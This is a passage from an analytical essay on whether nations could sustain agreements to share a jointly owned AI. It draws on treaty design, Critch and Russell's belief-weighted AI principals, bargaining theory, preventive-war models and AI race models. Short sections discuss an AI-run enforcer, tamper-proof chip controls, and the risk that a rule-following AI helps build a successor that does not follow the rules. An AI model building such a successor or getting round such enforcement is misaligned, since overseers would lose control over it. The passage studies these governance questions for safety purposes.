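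Finke raises a similar concern about treaties that limit AI development. If companies expect the limits to end on a fixed date, they can spend the preceding months preparing to expand, and they can lobby governments just as those governments have to decide whether to extend the limits. Finke compared several arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly deal with what happens when one state wants to leave.

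For limits on AI, Finke recommends a five-year period during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. The same design would be risky for an agreement to share gains, because a partner that expected to do better alone could reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire. The other partners would be safer if the old terms continued until everyone agreed to new ones, although a partner with a decisive advantage could ignore that rule too.

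Exit clauses involve a similar choice, because governments may refuse to sign a treaty that gives them too little freedom, or violate it later, but the winner can use an exit clause too. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but it allowed either side to withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty under a similar clause in 2003, and many other members still do not recognise it.

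Finke includes a right to withdraw mainly because a country outside the treaty might catch up with its members. Without that danger, he would recommend leaving the clause out. Partners in a shared AI could follow the same reasoning and allow withdrawal only in response to an outside threat, so that a partner could not cite its own success as a reason to leave. Finke proposes four months' notice, but roughly seven in ten of a sample of 86 earlier international agreements required longer. Even a long notice period helps the remaining partners only if they can use the time to protect themselves, for example by copying the model or building their own data centres.

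### Building an enforcer together

A winner that nobody can punish could break any of these terms. Forethought therefore considers whether the United States and China could jointly build an impartial, AI-run military force that would enforce their agreement and be strong enough to deter either from breaking it. In the past, such a force would have been an irresistible target, because whoever captured it would have controlled everyone else. Forethought hopes AI systems could be different, since the two countries would design them together and could in principle make them easy to verify and impossible to tamper with.

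A shared AI might play this role itself, as OscarD's proposal for a consensus superintelligence assumed. But Finke observes that a successful global AI project could become powerful compared with any single member state, which may deter governments from creating it. Governments would also need to be sure that the AI would work as designed. Patell and Guest write that getting an AI to reliably refuse forbidden requests is an unsolved technical problem. They add that an AI that follows the rules might help build a successor that doesn't. If designers made the rules permanent for every later generation, they could make a mistake impossible to correct.

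Automatic penalties would need less judgment. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest imagine a comparable system that locks or gradually disables a country's AI systems or weapons if that country attacks first. An enemy might trigger the system with false evidence, so a country would want to be able to override it. But its partners would have no reason to trust the system if the country could also override it after winning.

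Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building enforcement into AI chips. Each chip would come with a small security processor that could prove how the chip had been used and prevent forbidden uses. Two rival blocs could each supply their own version of this processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Each bloc could also make the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips, giving both a reason to make it strong. Third countries could trust the result as long as they did not expect the two blocs to conspire.

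This approach would suit a joint project because the partners could install the devices from the start. But an engineer could hide a flaw in the design that inspectors would miss, a government could stockpile ordinary chips in secret, and someone who broke into a single device might be able to steal a powerful model. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one in every thousand, they would have about a 63 percent chance of testing at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000.

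Building an enforcer also takes time. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could expand fairly quickly but very high assurance would take longer, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could need several years of development. The partners' shared interest in building an enforcer is strongest while none of them knows who will gain, but that is also when they have had the least chance to test it.

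## What happens when each side expects to be the one that gains?

The two powers in Moorhouse's examples agree about the odds, but real governments may disagree openly, each expecting a shared AI to favour its own side.

Economists disagree about whether sensible people can differ in this way. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same beliefs, and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. Muhamet Yildiz notes in *Bargaining with Optimism* (2010) that Aumann thought this result might count against the assumption of shared starting beliefs, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. Yildiz thinks there is the most room for disagreement about one-off events, because no long record exists to correct anyone. He also cites evidence that experienced negotiators have self-serving expectations. People seem to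 expect this bias in others without noticing their own.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell's model is about principals who disagree openly. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, and neither cares what colour it is. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, while Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. They must instruct the robot before anyone sees the cake.

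If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. But suppose it gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this bet to the even split, although they are risk-averse. If they thought the two colours equally likely, the bet would be worth only 15 to each. The bet beats the even split only if each is more than two thirds sure of being right.

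A robot that followed Harsanyi's rule could not carry out this bet. It would add up the two utilities using fixed weights. The colour affects neither utility, so the robot would have no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one. It would split the cake if Alice had between one third and two thirds of the weight, and otherwise give the whole cake to whoever had more weight.

### Weights that follow the forecasts

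Critch and Russell looked for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would help one principal without hurting the other. A policy here is a complete plan for what the AI will do after anything it might observe. They proved that a Pareto-optimal AI always chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the principals' starting weights. P₁ is the probability that the first principal's original beliefs assigned to the AI's observations so far, given its actions, and E₁ is the utility that this principal would now expect from the action, based on its own beliefs. P₂ and E₂ are the same for the second principal. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake multiplies her weight by 0.9 and his by 0.1. She then has 90 percent of the total weight and gets the whole cake.

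The proof begins with the fact that an AI can choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities it can deliver form a convex set. Any pair that can't be improved for one principal without making the other worse off therefore maximises some weighted sum of the two expected utilities. Critch and Russell then imagine a weighted coin that decides whether the real world is one where Alice's beliefs are correct and only her utility counts, or one where the same is true of Bob. The average payoff from this gamble equals the weighted sum, so the best policy for the two principals is also best for a single agent facing the gamble.

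That agent never sees the coin, but it can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, to work out which world it is probably in. A red cake makes Alice's world more likely, so the agent does more for Alice. If the principals hold the same beliefs, no observation makes either world more likely, so the weights stay fixed and the AI follows Harsanyi's rule.

Small differences in forecasting can compound quickly. Suppose one principal gives each of 100 independent events a 60 percent chance, while its partner gives each a 40 percent chance. Each event that happens multiplies the first principal's relative weight by 1.5, and each that doesn't divides it by 1.5. If 60 of the events happen, the first principal ends up with more than 3,000 times its partner's weight. A principal that considered an event impossible would permanently lose all its weight if that event happened.

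An AI like this gives more power to the better forecaster, even if its abilities would otherwise have helped both principals equally. Principals who openly disagree might therefore agree to a contract that shifts power between them, which principals in shared ignorance would have no reason to do. A principal can also win by luck, since one red cake is weak evidence that Alice is good at predicting colours.

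Critch and Russell see these bets as a way to make joint ownership attractive to nations that might otherwise race to build separate systems. They add that this works only if the principals are still "willing to uphold the contract" once they know who won.

### What the losing principal sees

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested such an agent in a simple computer game, where it moves around a grid that represents a frozen lake. One principal wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes its moves always work. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes each move has a 20 percent chance of slipping in the wrong direction.

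In the first run, moves always worked. The agent set off towards goal 2, but by the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves in a row, which had only about a 17 percent chance under the second principal's beliefs. It turned and went to goal 1. In the second run, moves could slip, and the first one did. The first principal had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

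The researchers also ran 100 simulations based on the losing principal's beliefs to estimate how much reward it would expect at each point. In the first run, its expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. Desai and colleagues warn that losing parties "may be tempted to end cooperation". The principals could not leave, so the experiment shows when the temptation would arise but not whether anyone would give in. A real partner that could still halt the project would have to get at least as much after losing a bet as by leaving, which limits how much the principals can stake.

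*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists other problems. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, and a policy that serves only one principal is also Pareto-optimal. The principals still have to bargain over the weights, and each will compare the result with what it could get on its own. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, Alice might do better to offer him some influence over the AI in exchange for the information than to bet against him.

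Critch also worries that principals might misreport their beliefs. In the cake example, suppose the robot starts with equal weights and Alice pretends to think the two colours equally likely. If the cake is red, she has 83 percent of the weight and still gets the whole cake. If it is green, she has 36 percent, enough to get half the cake. By her real beliefs, lying raises her expected utility from 27 to 29. Bob's falls to 18, so he would have done better with an even split.

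*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) makes a similar distinction between information and belief in a system where language models bet on their forecasts. Copies of one model that receive different background material have different information, while models that interpret the same material differently have different beliefs. However, the bets are meant to combine forecasts, not to decide whose interests an AI should serve.

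### Why the same confidence can prevent a deal

In Fearon's account of war, optimism on both sides can eliminate the bargaining range. Yildiz describes the same problem in lawsuits. Suppose a plaintiff thinks it will win with probability p₁, while the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at p₂. The court would award J, and a trial would cost the two sides c₁ and c₂. If neither minds risk, no settlement satisfies both when

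p₁ − p₂ > (c₁ + c₂) / J.

When each side expects to win, a bet can give them a reason to agree. Some litigants sign "high-low" contracts, under which the defendant pays a large agreed sum if it loses in court and a small one if it wins. They still pay for a trial, but each side can bet on its own forecast and avoid the most extreme awards.

Principals can do even better if they can observe the event they disagree about without a fight or a trial. If the two parties dividing $100 each think they have a 75 percent chance of winning a fight, each values fighting at $55 after the $20 cost, and no fixed division gives both that much. But if each is also 75 percent sure that its own economy will grow faster next year, a contract giving the whole $100 to the party with the faster-growing economy would be worth $75 to each, so both would sign it instead of fighting.

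Moorhouse's contest for 10,000 units, which is about rivals in a race, shows how this could work for more cautious parties. Suppose each power is 95 percent sure it will win. Each would want at least 6,310 units to give up the gamble, and there aren't enough units for both. But they could agree that the winner will keep 9,500 units and leave the loser 500. With equal starting weights and logarithmic utility, Critch and Russell's rule would give the same division.

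| Arrangement | Guaranteed amount worth the same to a power 95% sure of winning | The same, if it thought the odds were even |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 6,310 | 100 |
| Equal split | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Winner keeps 9,500, loser gets 500 | 8,200 | 2,179 |

The winner would also find this promise easier to keep than an equal split. It would have to give up 500 units instead of 5,000, so a much smaller penalty would be enough to hold it to the deal.

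A shared AI could make such bets easier to carry out, because it could adjust its priorities in response to anything it observed. But the principals would have to trust its observations. They would also have to agree in advance on what counts as winning, which is harder when the bet is about national power than when it is about the colour of a cake.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob each expect 27 from their bet, but they can't both be right. Whatever the colour, one will get 30 and the other nothing, while an even split would give them 40 in total. If their utilities are comparable, the bet therefore lowers the total by 10 in every case.

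Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country deciding whether to let an international organisation build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people would welcome the end of their old way of life, and expect the bridge to bring in enough goods and visitors to end it. The rest want to keep that way of life, and expect the bridge to bring only a few small conveniences. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks the organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to build it.

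He argues that an outside observer needs reasons to endorse a choice, and that people's preference for it is not itself a reason. The observer has to look at why they prefer it, and here their reasons contradict each other. The observer does not have to oppose the bridge either. Mongin's formal example has the same structure as the cake bet, with two people who hold opposite beliefs and want opposite outcomes. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, illustrates the idea with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

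Two governments can sign a contract without outside approval, but their citizens, other countries and the engineers who would build the AI might ask whether the governments' agreement is a good reason to support the project. The answer may depend on the alternative to the deal. An outsider who thought the odds in Moorhouse's contest were even would prefer an equal split to the 9,500–500 deal, but at those odds the deal is still worth more than 20 times as much to each power as no deal. Mongin's objection is therefore strongest when the parties could have agreed to share equally, and weaker when they would otherwise have fought or raced.

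Mongin also discusses a theorem about observers who try to form one set of beliefs and one set of values for a group. If such an observer respects every unanimous preference, it must generally either contradict itself or copy one member's beliefs or values. Critch and Russell's AI avoids this because it never forms a single set of beliefs for both principals. If Bob's beliefs predict badly, the AI gives his interests less weight but still judges them by his beliefs.

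Another of Mongin's examples shows why the principals should share what they know before betting. Two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, and each sees only their own. Both say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball, so an observer should conclude that the total is two, which is even. The two people will also change their minds if they hear each other's answers. Critch and Russell assume that their principals have already finished learning from each other in this way.

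### Waiting for the other side to change its mind

Optimists may also put off an agreement. In an example by Ali (2006), two people have two chances to divide a sum of money. Each is certain of making the final offer, which would let them take everything. If the sum is $100 and waiting costs 10 percent, each expects $90 from waiting, and no division today can give both that much.

The result changes if bargaining can go on for a long time. Yildiz proved in 2003 that people who will stay optimistic for long enough agree immediately. If both sides will be just as optimistic tomorrow, few deals will satisfy them both, so whoever makes the offer will have little to gain. Expecting to make tomorrow's offer therefore does not make waiting attractive.

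The delay returns if the two sides expect to learn. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz assumes that each side's bargaining power depends on how often it gets to make an offer, and that both sides revise their beliefs as they see who gets the chance. If both are optimistic, each expects the evidence to support its view and the other to give in. They can delay agreement even when both know from the start exactly when they will settle.

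In this model, optimism is the amount by which the two sides' estimates of their own chances of making an offer add up to more than 100 percent. In round t it equals D/(t + n), where D is the gap in their initial beliefs and n measures how firmly they hold them. Suppose one side expects to make half the offers and the other three quarters, so that their estimates add up to 125 percent. If D is 1, n is 4, and each round of delay shrinks what remains of the prize by 1 percent, Yildiz's formulas imply that they settle after five rounds of waiting, having lost about 5 percent of the prize. By then, optimism has fallen from 25 to 11 percent. It would take 95 rounds to become too small to matter, but the two sides settle once they are learning too slowly to make waiting worthwhile.

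Watanabe's study of malpractice lawsuits in Florida, which Yildiz reviews, fits this account well. It estimates that plaintiffs initially gave themselves a 96 percent chance of winning, while defendants put the plaintiffs' chance at 30 percent. Plaintiffs won about half the time. Settlements took 1.7 years on average.

Partners negotiating over a shared AI might wait in the same way, each expecting the next test results or economic figures to strengthen its case. Deadlines can make this worse. Simsek and Yildiz (2014), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, find that optimists tend to delay agreement until just before a deadline, and that elections can cause a similar delay. Yildiz calculates that the parties can lose about half of what they have to divide by waiting for a deadline.

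Bets could prevent much of this delay. Yildiz (2002), in *Bargaining over Risky Assets*, shows that if the parties can share every risk and bet on every event they disagree about, they can always reach an efficient deal at once. Waiting would only reduce their chances to bet, because nobody can bet on a question after learning the answer. Critch and Russell's optimists can sign immediately because their contract includes the bets whose absence makes the optimists in *Waiting to Persuade* wait.

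This result also assumes that each offer expires before more news arrives. If Alice leaves an offer open, Bob can wait for the news and accept only if it has made the offer good for him. Alice will therefore offer nothing worth accepting. A treaty that stayed open for signature while the AI's effects became clear would let governments wait in the same way.

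## Does better forecasting make breakdown more likely?

A forecast of who will gain from a shared AI can make an agreement break down or help it survive. Much depends on who sees the forecast and whether any party can still leave the agreement when the forecast arrives.

| When the forecast arrives | If everyone sees it | If only one party sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | Nobody can insure against whatever it settles, though the parties may still agree in order to avoid the costs of a split | The informed party may refuse an offer that looks fair to the others |
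| After signing, while parties can still leave | It may drive out a party that now expects to lose power, or reassure one that feared losing it | A party that learns it will lose may leave, while one that learns it will gain has reason to keep quiet |
| After it is too late to leave | It can't cause a breakdown, and may help the parties use the AI better | It can't cause a breakdown, but the informed party may profit at the others' expense |

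### How public news destroys insurance

The economist Jack Hirshleifer found in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) that public news can leave everyone who hears it worse off. He describes people who own only corn and don't know how much they will have next year. They can trade next year's corn today, including promises of corn due only if the harvest is good, or only if it is bad.

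In his main example, each person has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if the harvest is good, which has a 60 percent chance, or 80 if it is bad. Someone who secretly learned that the harvest would be good could sell the rights to the 80 units before anyone else knew they were worthless, and use the proceeds to increase next year's corn from 200 units to 333. If everyone learned it at once, prices would adjust immediately and each person would end up with the same amount of corn as without the news, so the community would gain nothing from it.

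Public news does harm when people face different risks. Suppose one farmer's land does well in wet years and another's in dry years. The lucky farmer will harvest 100 units and the other 25, as in Moorhouse's smaller example. If they agree to share before they know the weather, each gets 62.5 units for certain. If a reliable forecast comes first, the lucky farmer won't share, so before the forecast each faces a gamble worth only 56.25 units. Each would give up as much as 6.25 units to delay the forecast until they had signed. Hirshleifer concluded that a risk-averse community would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until people had traded. Economists call this harm from early news the Hirshleifer effect.

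The effect is much larger in Moorhouse's contest for 10,000 units, where each power values an even chance of winning them all at only 100. If a perfect forecast identifies the winner before the powers sign an agreement, that power no longer needs insurance against losing. Each power would give up as much as 4,900 of the 5,000 units from an equal split to keep the forecast from coming before they sign.

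In Hirshleifer's markets, news that arrives after people have traded does no such harm, because the trades are final. An agreement on a shared AI becomes final only when nobody can gain by leaving it, which may be years after the parties sign. Until then, news can still undo the insurance the agreement provides, though in Moorhouse's contest it would have to push one power's chance of winning below about 8 percent.

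Forecasts can also be useful. In another version of Hirshleifer's example, people can invest a little corn to improve either a good harvest or a bad one, but not both. Public news about which harvest is coming is then valuable because it lets everyone make the right investment. The working paper *The Two Faces of Information* finds that public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but makes it harder for them to insure each other. A partner that knew a shared AI would leave it behind could start building factories or data centres earlier, but would have more trouble finding anyone to insure it.

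People who disagree may pay for a forecast that does the group little good. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, though knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who is sure of winning $90 won't pay for the whole race, but several owners who are each sure of winning might share the cost. Partners who each expect a shared AI to favour them could support a joint forecasting programme for the same reason, even if its results would destroy their agreement.

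A party may also want a forecast that nobody else sees. In the $100 example, suppose the responder secretly learned its own strength before answering an offer of $30. Its average payoff would rise from $30 to $42.50, so it would pay up to $12.50 for the forecast. Partners may therefore find shared ignorance hard to preserve, even when it benefits them as a group.

### A shift that could go either way

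The traders in Hirshleifer's model lose their insurance but never fight. Fearon's model of preventive war can show how news might lead to a fight, although he assumed that both sides know exactly how power will shift.

In the earlier example, A and B divide a prize worth 1 every year and would each lose 3 in a fight. B can get 2 by fighting now, and it attacks if it expects A's chance of winning to rise from 50 percent to above about 58.9 percent. Suppose that from next year on, A's chance will be either 70 percent or 30 percent, with equal probability, and neither side knows which.

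At 70 percent, B will get nothing from next year on. At 30 percent, A will have to leave B 40 percent of the prize each year. On average, B's prospects are as good as if the balance of power weren't going to change, so B stays, and A needs to give it only 20 percent of this year's prize.

Then suppose both sides see a forecast of which way power will shift.

| How often the forecast is right | A's average chance of winning next year, when the forecast favours A | Most B can get by waiting | How often B attacks |
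|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | 50% | 2.80 | Never |
| 70% | 58% | 2.08 | Never |
| 75% | 60% | 1.90 | Half the time |
| 100% | 70% | 1.00 | Half the time |

The forecast doesn't affect whether B attacks until it is right more than about 72 percent of the time. Above that accuracy, B attacks whenever the forecast favours A, which happens half the time, so further improvements in accuracy don't make war more likely.

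B gains from a perfect forecast. Without a forecast, A expects 8 and B expects 2. With one, B gets 2 when it fights and 3.6 when the forecast is in its favour, an average of 2.8, while A's average falls to 4.2. Each war destroys 6, so together they lose 3 on average. A would therefore want to prevent the forecast, and could compensate B by giving it all of this year's prize, which would also bring B's expected total to 2.8.

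B attacks just as often if only B sees the forecast. If only A sees it, the two can stay at peace, because A will hide a forecast that it is about to grow stronger, and B has no reason to believe A when A claims to have seen the opposite.

In this example, only B ever has a reason to attack, because A always makes the offers. In a real partnership, whichever side grew stronger might set the terms. Both sides would then have a chance of taking everything, so a forecast would cause a war only if its accuracy exceeded about 89 percent. Above that level, war would be certain, because the side forecast to lose would attack.

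Peace that depends on ignorance may eventually leave the loser with nothing. If B stays and A's chance rises to 70 percent, B gets a fifth of the prize in the first year and none of it afterwards, although it could have expected 2 from fighting. If the forecast had been hidden from B, it would have good reason to feel cheated, especially as A takes the whole benefit of peace in this example. Someone who only counted wars would still consider hiding the forecast a success.

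### When ignorance causes the breakdown

With different odds, the same forecast can save the agreement. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that A's chance of winning will rise to 70 percent, and that otherwise it will stay at 50 percent. A's chance will then average 65 percent, which is enough to make B attack if it learns nothing more. With a perfect public forecast, B keeps to the agreement in the quarter of cases where power won't shift, so the risk of war falls from 100 to 75 percent.

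An imperfect forecast could prevent even more wars. B will stay if it thinks the chance of a large shift is below about 44 percent. In 100 cases, a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not power will shift, predicts no shift in 35. B then puts the chance of a shift at 43 percent and stays, so war breaks out in only the other 65. But in 15 of the 35 cases where B stays, the forecast is wrong and B later loses everything.

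In this model, B decides whether to attack based on the average shift it expects. If that average is small enough that B would stay without a forecast, a forecast can only endanger the peace, but it can only help if the average is large enough that B would otherwise attack. News about *who* will gain is therefore dangerous when the parties have roughly even chances, while news about *whether* anyone will gain much may calm a party that already expects to fall behind.

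A partner in a shared AI might fear that another partner's factories will give that other partner a large lead. Good evidence that the AI will spread slowly through both economies could persuade the worried partner to stay. Expecting a large gain can also destabilise a race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models competition between the United States and China and finds that the prospect of AI-made "wonder weapons" makes that competition less stable.

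### Watching for a new weapon

In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) model uncertain power shifts in more detail. Two states bargain repeatedly while a new military technology might reach either of them. Both know the odds but can't change them, and neither can commit to not exploiting the technology. They decide whether to fight based on the shift they expect, which may never happen.

Let λ_A and λ_B be the chances that each state will get the technology in the next period. Let p₀₀ be A's chance of winning a war when neither has it, p₁₀ when only A has it, p₀₁ when only B has it, and p₁₁ when both do. The expected shift in A's chance of winning is

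λ_A(1 − λ_B)(p₁₀ − p₀₀) + (1 − λ_A)λ_B(p₀₁ − p₀₀) + λ_Aλ_B(p₁₁ − p₀₀).

Suppose states A and B are evenly matched, and that a state would win a war 90 percent of the time if it alone had the technology. If each has a 20 percent chance of getting the technology in the next period, the expected shift in their chances of winning is zero. If A's chance is only 2 percent and B's is still 20, A expects its chance of winning to fall by about seven percentage points. Bas and Coe find that when the expected shift is close enough to zero, neither state starts a war before one of them has the technology. When the expected shift is large, the state that expects to fall behind may attack before either has it.

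In their model, states may also fight now because they fear a later war. Whichever state got the weapon first might attack to stop the other from getting it too. In Fearon's version, power always shifts towards the same side, so the declining side fears only a worse peace settlement later.

States have less reason to fight when they have no idea what the next technology will be. Most new weapons barely change the balance of power, so these states should expect little change from the next one. Once they have seen a weapon's effects elsewhere, they can forecast more confidently, which increases the risk of war. In New Zealand in the early nineteenth century, Maori tribes that had bought muskets from European ships attacked tribes that had none. Bas and Coe think the armed tribes attacked partly because they expected their neighbours to get muskets soon.

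They also apply the model to the Six-Day War of 1967. Israel and Egypt both had nuclear weapons programmes, but Israel's was much closer to success, so Egypt had a motive to attack first. Some historians argue that Israel feared an Egyptian strike on its reactor at Dimona and attacked Egypt's air force to prevent one. Other historians dispute how important the nuclear programme was.

### Hidden progress

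After one state has a weapon, it may watch its rival's efforts to copy the weapon. Suppose the leader would win a war 90 percent of the time while it alone had the weapon, and 50 percent once its rival had it too. Suppose also that after a war each side would lose a twentieth of the prize every year forever, and that next year's prize is again worth 0.9 times this year's. By Bas and Coe's formula, the leader attacks if its rival's chance of success each year is above about 5.6 percent.

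A rival's chance of success usually grows as its programme advances. The leader would rather delay a war, so it may wait to attack until the rival seems close to success. If it can see the programme clearly, it can attack just before the rival succeeds. If it can't see the programme at all, it has to allow for success in any of many years, and the chance in any one year may never seem high enough to justify an attack. Secrecy therefore makes war less likely but gives the rival a better chance of getting the weapon.

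Bas and Coe think this may help explain why the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. American intelligence thought the first Soviet test would most likely come by 1953, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952, but it came in 1949. Other scholars argue that the United States held back because its forces were too weak, or because the public would have considered an unprovoked attack immoral. Bas and Coe reply that the United States rebuilt its forces in only two years after the test, so it could have prepared earlier if it had expected the bomb sooner. They accept that their model can't settle which explanation is right.

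In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, both sides know how the chance of success changes over time. In their 2016 paper, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, one state can invest in a nuclear programme while the other sees its progress imperfectly. The second state again waits until the bomb seems close. The bomb sometimes takes it by surprise, and it may also attack by mistake because it overestimates the programme. Better intelligence could reduce both kinds of error, but Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* warns that, in this model, a policy meant to discourage some states from seeking nuclear weapons may encourage others.

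In another article, Bas and Coe examine when states can agree to end such a programme. They find that a deal is most likely early on or when the programme seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and continue its programme. Their work concerns a rival's weapons, but a government might similarly delay joining a shared AI if forecasts suggested that its own laboratory would soon give it a stronger position.

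### What racing teams do with information

Models of AI races describe the danger that rivals will neglect safety to win. They can't directly show whether partners will abandon a shared AI, but they may apply to partners that keep separate laboratories in case the agreement fails.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, the highest enmity in the model, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a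 disaster.

The risk of disaster depends on what the teams know when they choose their safety levels. With two teams, their formulas give these results:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, and capability matters a lot (e = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Moderate enmity, and capability matters less (e = 0.5, µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

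In the first row, teams that know nothing choose full safety. Cutting safety slightly would improve a team's chance of winning a little, but it would also add risk in the half of cases where the team was going to win anyway. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk to compensate. When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is. If e is 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because its rival would try to overtake it if it were more careful.

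In this model, it is always safest for teams to know nothing. But when there is less enmity between teams, complete openness can be safer than letting each team know only about itself, as the second row shows. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend sharing information in some races and keeping it secret in others. They also suggest merging teams into joint projects to reduce enmity.

In their model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. They consider two states with performance levels k₁ and k₂, where performance is again capability minus safety. The first state wins with probability

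e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A state ahead by 0.1 has a 62 percent chance of winning if m is 5 and an 88 percent chance if m is 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that it is at least as safe for neither state to know either capability as for each to know only its own. Making both capabilities public can increase or reduce the risk, because states compete less if they learn that they are far apart but cut corners on safety if they learn that they are close. In the case they plot, which has high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Openness is therefore more likely to help early in a technology's development, when luck matters more than a small lead.

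Their historical examples provide weaker support. They say the United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles in the late 1950s because it wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. But by 1961 it knew that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. It had more than 1,000 by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. The space race fits better, because American leaders gave their own satellite programme little priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, and they launched a satellite four months later.

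Their model also leaves out bargaining. They argue that the winner of such a race might gain so much power, so suddenly, that it makes little sense to treat the rivals as dividing benefits between them. Partners in a shared AI do bargain over its benefits. If the partners learned that they were equally capable, they might race harder in their own laboratories but also accept an even split of the joint project's benefits more readily.

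Two recent papers on AI races consider other kinds of uncertainty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* looks at two countries that can either pause or race to superintelligence at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A country that is sure it will win may choose to race, but uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible can leave neither country sure of victory. In *Racing to Ruin*, when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, AI firms want to stop if and only if their rivals do. Because they can't monitor each other perfectly, each may keep going in the hope that the others will give up first. Better information about what rivals are doing would help here, though better forecasts of who is likely to win might not.

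### How openness can backfire

Partners in a shared AI need to know whether the others are keeping the agreement, but the evidence may also reveal who is pulling ahead. Kreps recommends more openness between rivals and hopes it will correct mistaken fears. But openness could give a partner a reason to leave if that partner has underestimated how far ahead another is.

Arms control has a related problem. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Often no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

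In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, applies this reasoning to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor any AI training run above a certain size. Records of chip use could show whether each country was complying. They might also reveal how quickly it could mobilise its computing power, where it had shortages and how its best laboratory worked. AI could help inspectors detect violations, but also help them work out secrets from the same records.

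Daley fears a vicious circle. A government worried about spying will share less information, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. The rival, or opponents of the agreement at home, will then demand more intrusive checks, which make the first government more worried about spying. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

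Daley suggests slowing this circle by designing monitoring systems that reveal only whether a country is complying, and by letting that country check what the systems have collected. Governments could test such systems together before negotiating a treaty, although the systems would still leak some secrets.

Daley thinks countries are most likely to accept monitoring when neither is sure that a lead will last. If the leading country concluded from a forecast that its advantage would be permanent, it would have little reason to give its rival any warning. The country behind would want monitoring more than ever. A forecast could therefore end an agreement before either country had gained a decisive advantage, because one of them expected to gain it soon.

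Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* finds that political uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

The partners in a shared AI could try to keep information about compliance separate from forecasts of who will gain. They could share records of how each used its computing power, and put off any joint study of the future balance of power until their agreement was hard to leave. But these records would also help a partner forecast who would gain, and a partner could make such a forecast in secret.

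## What have experiments and earlier agreements shown?

Historians can rarely measure what leaders privately knew or how much they cared about the future, so past wars are a weak test of these theories. Experimenters can control both. They give participants real money to divide, tell them how the odds will change, and count how often they fight.

### Shifting power in the laboratory

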